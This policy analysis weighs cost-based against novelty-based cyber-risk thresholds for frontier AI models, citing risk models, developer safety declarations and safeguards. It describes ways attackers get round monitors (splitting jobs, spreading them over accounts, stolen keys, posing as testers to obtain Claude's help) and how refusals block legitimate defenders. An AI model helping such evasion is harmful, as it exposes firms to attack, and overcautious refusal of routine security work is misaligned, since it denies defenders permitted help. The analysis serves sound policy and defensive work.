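The template doesn't fully fit the cost criterion. A model that lets an apprentice attack a hundred times as many firms doesn't make the apprentice more skilled, so it could pass the fourth step. A developer could fix this by adding a claim about the cost per success. The template also assumes that risks acceptable on their own don't add up to an unacceptable one, but many small attacks can break that assumption by overloading defenders or hitting shared suppliers. Developers of the strongest models can no longer credibly claim that their models lack the ability, because those models have completed whole practice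 networks. These developers would have to argue that safeguards stop criminals from using the ability, which is harder to prove.

### Estimating the extra harm

Google's current threshold refers to additional expected harm. A developer can estimate expected harm for each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss per success. The additional harm is the difference between the estimates with and without AI. This avoids choosing between the two criteria, but it requires four numbers that nobody knows well.

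#### SaferAI's nine models

The research organisation SaferAI made the most detailed attempt in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. SaferAI built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model divides an attack into steps that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Modest help at every step therefore compounds. If AI raises the chance at each of six steps from 80% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds doubles from 26% to 53%.

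For the baseline, SaferAI used incident data that mostly came from before criminals widely adopted AI, and one specialist reviewed each model. To estimate how AI systems of various abilities would change the numbers, it approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks and estimated, among other things, how many criminals would carry out a given attack and how often they would succeed if they had an AI able to solve each task. Each expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence. After a discussion led by experienced forecasters, they all estimated again.

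Collecting estimates from experts was slow because the model of ransomware attacks on small companies required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the experts covered only that model. To scale up the process, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the models, risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. All four numbers contributed to the increase, so AI seemed to raise both the quantity and the quality of attacks. But the experts' answers varied widely, and much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the loss per attack than for the chances of success. This matters for the cost criterion, which depends mainly on the number of attacks. One expert put a number at a third of its baseline value, which would suggest that AI discourages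 criminals.

The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware model as a whole, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. SaferAI advised against using its exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about this work, objected that the number of attacks might rise sharply once a type of attack became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing money would then improve their defences. Krys, one of SaferAI's researchers, agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static. They use one figure for the number of attacks per criminal, so they can't capture what happens after the first successes. This is another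 form of the uncertainty about ε.

#### A dollar figure for a whole release

Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to all cybercrime. They started from other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided this total among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it, about $50 billion of it from low-skill crimes such as phishing and ordinary malware.

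The researchers set most of the inputs themselves, without consulting a panel of experts, and they call the result an illustration. The result is also proportional to the starting total. It would be about $14 billion or $136 billion at the ends of the interval for that total, and only about $2.3 billion if the calculation started from the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. The calculation also assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. If they prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the result would fall to about $31 billion. The calculation also holds the loss per attack constant, which leaves out the systemic harm from overloaded responders that would raise the result.

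Despite this, the method is useful for comparing ways of releasing a model. Anterola and colleagues used $1 billion a year as a reference point. The figure comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what open access would allow. They concluded that public access to the most advanced models was above the reference point and that internal use was clearly below it. Vetted access might be acceptable, depending on how well the vetting worked.

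#### Keeping the estimate up to date

To deal with static models, Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables, each with a probability for every state it can be in. A change in one variable updates all those connected to it. In their phishing example, the variables include how convincing the messages are, how many attacks defenders detect and how quickly defenders adapt. Experts would estimate the initial probabilities, with more confident experts given more weight, and data from real incidents would gradually replace their estimates.

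Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing the network on new attacks, which is never done for most risk estimates. After an attack such as the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, researchers could give the network only the earlier data and check whether it would have predicted the attack. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI attacks is scarce, and that security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to win customers. They offer a method but no single definitive threshold, because society has to decide how much risk is intolerable.

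Other attempts have faced the same shortage of evidence. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* turns test results into estimates of the risk from worms, but rates all the estimates as highly uncertain because the sample was small and the evidence fragmentary.

### Does the novelty criterion avoid these problems?

Recognising a new attack is easier than measuring a cost saving, because one success can be enough evidence and nobody has to guess how criminals respond to prices.

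The criterion also covers attacks that were merely very scarce, though, so evaluators have to decide how scarce, in which year and for whom, which again means choosing a baseline and an attacker. Anterola and colleagues also need several grades to separate finding flaws from carrying out whole attacks. They count TitanCA, which found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, as automated discovery, but not as the ability to break into hardened targets from start to finish.

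The larger problem is timing. Jackson and colleagues think developers focus too much on currently unlikely novel threats, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched company. Meanwhile, many small improvements to ordinary attacks could shift the balance towards attackers before any threshold is reached. Nobody can write a test in advance for a completely new method, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, along with plans to revise the safety case and respond. These measures help much less with open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

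Novelty doesn't remove the need to estimate harm either. A zero-day in a program with 200 users is new and nearly harmless. To decide how much a new ability matters, a developer still has to judge who would use it and what they would damage, and the developer has even less data for this than for ordinary attacks.

### A threshold in two stages

These weaknesses suggest using a cost measurement for an early alert and an estimate of harm for the decision. The alert can be crude because a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI already does something similar. It sets test scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, and it can order a deeper investigation when a model reaches them. The figures below are invented.

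The alert is based on the cost per success of getting through a set of weakly defended practice networks, measured over 100 runs with a fixed token budget. The baseline is what the same work would cost people without generative AI, and the developer may not substitute the price of using another AI model. The alert goes off if the saving could plausibly be tenfold, meaning the top of the confidence interval reaches ten. A working exploit for an unknown flaw in a hardened system would also set it off, since there may be no earlier price to compare it with.

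Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times at $100 per run and succeeds 20 times. Each success costs $500, compared with $5,000 for a human expert. The measured saving is tenfold, and the true saving is probably between six- and fifteenfold, so the alert goes off. Before releasing the model, the developer has to warn security agencies, give independent reviewers access and estimate the extra harm. It can't conclude from the alert alone that the model is too dangerous to sell.

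The firm limit is $1 billion a year in extra expected harm, or 0.2% of the $500 billion estimate for all cybercrime. To estimate the harm from ordinary attacks, the reviewers add the costs that the test left out. Negotiating and laundering still cost $2,000 per successful attack, so the total cost of an attack falls from $7,000 to $2,500, a factor of 2.8. The reviewers start from 10,000 successful attacks a year and assume that each new victim loses $100,000. They also consider a rare disaster, in which criminals use the model to find a flaw in widely shared software and cause $40 billion in losses.

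| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent ε | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 6,700 | 18,000 | 36,900 |
| Harm from extra ordinary attacks | $0.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Added yearly chance of the disaster | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected harm from the disaster | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Total with open access | $1.1 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
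| Total if vetting cuts criminal use to a fifth | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion |

If the reviewers consider the middle case twice as likely as each of the others, the average is $4.1 billion with open access. Every case is above the limit, so the developer can't offer the model to everyone, and the disagreement about ε doesn't affect that decision. With vetting, the average is $0.8 billion and the developer can sell the model, although the high case would still exceed the limit.

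If an equally capable open-weight model were already available, restricting the model under assessment might achieve little. The regulator could then grant an exception, provided it published its reasons and kept the baseline unchanged, so that later models would still be compared with a world without generative AI.

The reviewers would repeat the estimate every six months using new incident data, since criminals and defenders will both have adjusted. Their most important check would be whether vetting cuts criminal use to a fifth of what it would be under open access. Anterola and colleagues list the evidence an auditor would need, including how often false identities pass the checks, users get round the safeguards and thieves take over customers' accounts. If an audit found that criminal use was still at 30%, the average would rise to $1.2 billion, and the developer would have to tighten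 its checks or withdraw the model.

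## What each criterion would restrict, and when it would have applied

A developer has to add safeguards when its model crosses a threshold. The safeguards that stop thousands of ordinary attacks differ from those that stop a single new exploit, so the choice of criterion affects both what the developer restricts and when it starts.

### Catching an attacker who needs volume

When a gang attacks 5,000 small firms through a company's AI service, its agents have to send commands to thousands of unrelated networks. The company can count those networks and act on the count without having to recognise any one command as criminal. If it closes the gang's account after the agents have tried 100 firms, then at the success rate in the invented case, the gang will have broken into ten firms and caused $600,000 in losses instead of $30 million.

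Rate limits and identity checks slow the gang further. If each account can connect to only 20 outside networks a day, the gang would need 250 days to try every firm with one account, or 25 accounts to finish in ten days. Extra accounts are harder to get if the company asks for proof of identity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes safeguards of this kind. A two-stage monitor checks users' prompts, the model's answers and the commands it sends to other programs. OpenAI also adds up each account's risk over time and gives strikes, which can lead to expert review.

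However, OpenAI designed these safeguards mainly for attackers who run sustained campaigns with custom tools. Its threat model distinguishes these campaigns from "conventional cyber abuse" such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware, and the attack on 5,000 firms is much closer to conventional abuse. OpenAI also trains the model to refuse to write malware or steal passwords, which would still hinder the gang somewhat. Among the companies whose thresholds the Frontier Model Forum lists, Meta comes closest to covering high-volume crime, with a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

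Criminals can also hide the volume. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may split a job into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, and some attackers have used stolen access keys. OpenAI says in *Cyber Safety* that it intends to move from checking accounts to checking single requests in most cases. This would be easier on honest users but could make volume harder to see, because a single request doesn't show that the same customer has already attacked 300 firms.

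### Stopping a single new exploit

Monitoring works less well when an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of attempts at misuse. The gang could still attack 250 of the 5,000 firms, and would get into about 25. Someone who wants an exploit for an unknown flaw could open 20 sessions from fresh accounts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 64%. The company can close the account afterwards, but the attacker would still have the exploit.

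The main safeguard therefore has to come before anyone uses the model. A company can release it to a small group, check who those people are and widen access gradually. Google reasons that a small, private release may pose substantially less risk than a public one. If a model has reached Google's critical cyber level, the company also requires a safety case before releasing it externally.

Vetting can fail too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people can fake credentials or change employers, that trusted organisations can have dishonest staff, and that checking applicants by hand is hard at scale. A dishonest customer in a group of 50 could do as much damage with one exploit as a dishonest customer among a million.

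A model with this ability is also dangerous inside the company that built it, because someone could steal it or it could attack something during a test. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical capability in Astra, it restricted the model's network access and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and moved tests into isolated environments. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever it was used as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt dangerous actions. A developer would have less reason to take these precautions with a model that only made known attacks cheaper.

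### Why refusals also block defenders

The cost criterion concerns known techniques, which security staff use every day. A contractor who looks after 300 small firms might ask a model to run a public exploit against each client's remote-access program to find out who still needs the patch. A gang would make nearly the same request. The contractor has permission, but the commands don't show it. The contractor could say so, but the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got help from Claude by falsely claiming to be testers.

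OpenAI tries to manage this by grading requests by risk. The model helps fully with low-risk work that could serve either attack or defence. With riskier work, such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning, it helps as much as it can without giving dangerous details. It refuses harmful actions against other people's systems. The contractor's request would probably fall into the middle grade, even though it is routine maintenance.

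If the monitor suspects misuse, OpenAI sends the request to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI admits that this sometimes happens to legitimate users. In its tests on practice networks, GPT-5.2 completed 47% of the scenarios, compared with 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Refusing to explain known techniques also does little to stop criminals, who can get many exploits from free programs such as Metasploit. AI adds the labour to use them on thousands of targets. A limit on the number of targets addresses that directly and would inconvenience only the few defenders who work at the same scale.

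### What developers have declared

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, so this had probably happened by then. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the threshold.

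Google's most recent case is Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it went first to selected defenders through the Fairwind Program. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* adds that the US government also got early access. Besides Fairwind, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch, and action against accounts.

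| Date | Model | Decision | Stated reason | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Results of early-warning tests | Precautionary measures against misuse |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Same | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 multi-stage attacks | Same measures continued |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | Stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor | Same measures continued |
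| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as high, as a precaution | Passed all three sets of cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule out high | Refusals, monitoring, account strikes, identity checks, rerouting to a weaker model |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Release to selected organisations only | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | Access limited to trusted partners |
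| 7 August and 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out, then declared | Internal tests and expert assessments, then longer trials on hardened products | Isolated testing, protected weights, monitoring of reasoning, paused internal work |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Phased release, starting with vetted defenders | Google said that abilities "at this level" require phases | Vetting, refusals, monitoring, account enforcement |

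The entries for Mythos Preview and Argon describe how the companies released each model, which doesn't mean the companies declared that it had crossed a formal threshold.

#### How close the first high rating was

OpenAI had expected for some time that its models would reach its high level. It judged that GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex all fell short, but with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it predicted that models would reach that level "in the near future". In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as if every new model might reach it. It pointed out that scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

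When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called it the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). According to the more cautious system card, OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the tests for all three, but OpenAI considered those tests necessary but not sufficient.

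GPT-5.2-Codex had failed on consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher on the test that OpenAI uses to measure it. The test involves finding and exploiting flaws in 34 web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With three attempts at each application, that is a difference of about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the practice networks was clearer. The share of scenarios completed rose from 53% to 80%, although one success in 16 attempts counted as completing a scenario.

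In Irregular's outside tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2. It solved none of the challenges in a harder set that requires planning a multi-stage attack. Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's precaution was reasonable, but another evaluator could have taken it one model earlier or later.

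### The same models under each criterion

This comparison uses two hypothetical rules. The cost rule flags a model if it could plausibly make breaking into weakly defended networks ten times cheaper for a small criminal than it would be without generative AI. The novelty rule flags a model if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems with little expert help. The table's results are judgements based on public tests and reported attacks.

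| Model | Cost rule | Novelty rule | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Borderline | No | Unsure about cost, fairly sure about novelty |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Probably | No | Moderately sure |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Probably not | Fairly sure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes | Very sure |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Very sure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Probably | Sure about cost, unsure about novelty |

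The cost rule would have applied two to five months before the novelty rule, or about eight months before if the borderline Gemini 2.5 models count. It would probably have covered Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and almost certainly GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, whereas the novelty rule would not have applied until Mythos Preview in April. A criminal's use of Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations in 2025 also supports an early date.

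Google's threshold was already close to a cost rule when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off its alert. It required a tenfold reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks, and Google's experts concluded that the model hadn't reached it. The threshold no longer mentions cost, but Google still uses its hard challenges to estimate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of these challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts, although Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those two properly.

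The evidence on Argon is more limited. Google says the model found a flaw that other advanced models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world, and that the flaw had exposed sensitive personal information. This suggests Argon is good at finding unknown flaws, but hospital software is often easier to break than a modern browser.

The novelty rule would not have flagged any model in the table that the cost rule missed, because a model that can break into hardened systems can usually also help with easy ones. A specialised tool could be flagged by the novelty rule alone. Big Sleep, the Google agent that found a flaw in SQLite in late 2024, searched for flaws but didn't run whole attacks. If any unknown flaw counted as novel, the novelty rule could have applied to Big Sleep a year before the cost rule applied to Gemini 3 Pro.

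Which criterion would have applied first therefore depends on how each is worded. On the public evidence, a novelty rule limited to new classes of flaw would not have applied to any of these models. A cost rule that required a tenfold saving on a whole attack, including negotiating and laundering the ransom, might not have applied to Mythos Preview either, because the estimated saving was two- to threefold.

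### What restrictions cost defenders

The three trusted-access programmes differ in when they check a user. OpenAI lets anyone who logs in use GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber abilities and asks for proof of identity only if they often do high-risk work. Individuals can verify themselves online, companies can apply for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model can ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Anthropic and Google chose the first users of Mythos Preview and Argon in advance. OpenAI's approach suits a model that makes known attacks cheaper, while choosing users in advance suits one that can produce new exploits.

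There is little public data on how many defenders these measures hold back. OpenAI expects them to affect "a very small portion" of its traffic but gives no figure. A small share of all traffic could still be a large share of security work, since most people use coding models for other things.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the staff or money to pass strict vetting and so lose access to useful AI. Anthropic's scheme had about 50 partner organisations by late May 2026. The contractor with 300 clients is unlikely to be a partner in such a scheme, though its clients are the kind of firms that cheap attacks reach. The clients would still benefit if a partner found and reported flaws in the software they use, as Google says Argon did for hospitals.

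### How soon open-weight models catch up

A restriction protects victims only until criminals can get the same ability elsewhere. In AISI's comparison, the open-weight GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by four to five months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as high capability in cybersecurity, so criminals could probably download a comparable model by about July 2026. OpenAI had predicted that such abilities would spread rapidly.

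On AISI's wider estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of Astra between January and April 2027. These dates could be too early, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier trend and a model that matches another on short tasks may still be worse at whole attacks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast a later range for models as capable as Mythos Preview, between November 2026 and May 2027.

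Even a delay of a few months can be valuable if it gives software makers time to find and fix flaws for all their customers, as Mozilla did for Firefox. It helps less against cheap attacks on firms that don't install published patches, because many of those firms will be just as exposed when the open-weight model arrives. The delay still protects the people whom criminals would have attacked in the meantime.

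### An early, broad trigger or a late, narrow one

Supporters of a late trigger can argue that the strictest safeguards are expensive and should go where the danger is greatest. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous controls. An early trigger would restrict techniques that criminals can already use without AI, and it would probably push some criminals to open-weight models, where nobody can monitor them. Defenders would also lose help with routine work.

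One argument for an early trigger is that nearly all the reported AI-assisted attacks used familiar techniques. A company that waited for new techniques would have had no formal reason to act during those attacks. Another is that safeguards take time to build. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of intensive work, and less than seven months passed between that model's high rating and Astra's critical rating. A company that started building safeguards only when a model could break into hardened systems might have to delay the model's release or release it with untested ones.

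The early trigger seems better supported, provided that it brings light safeguards. Suppose a service has a million customers, 1,000 of them criminals, and its monitor flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. That is 900 criminals and 9,990 honest customers. Blocking everyone flagged would cut off about 11 honest customers for every criminal, which is hard to justify for a model that only makes known attacks cheaper. Asking them for proof of identity would take most of the honest customers a few minutes and make it harder for the criminals to come back under another name. With a model that can produce new exploits, neither response would be enough, because the monitor would miss 100 criminals and each might need only one session.
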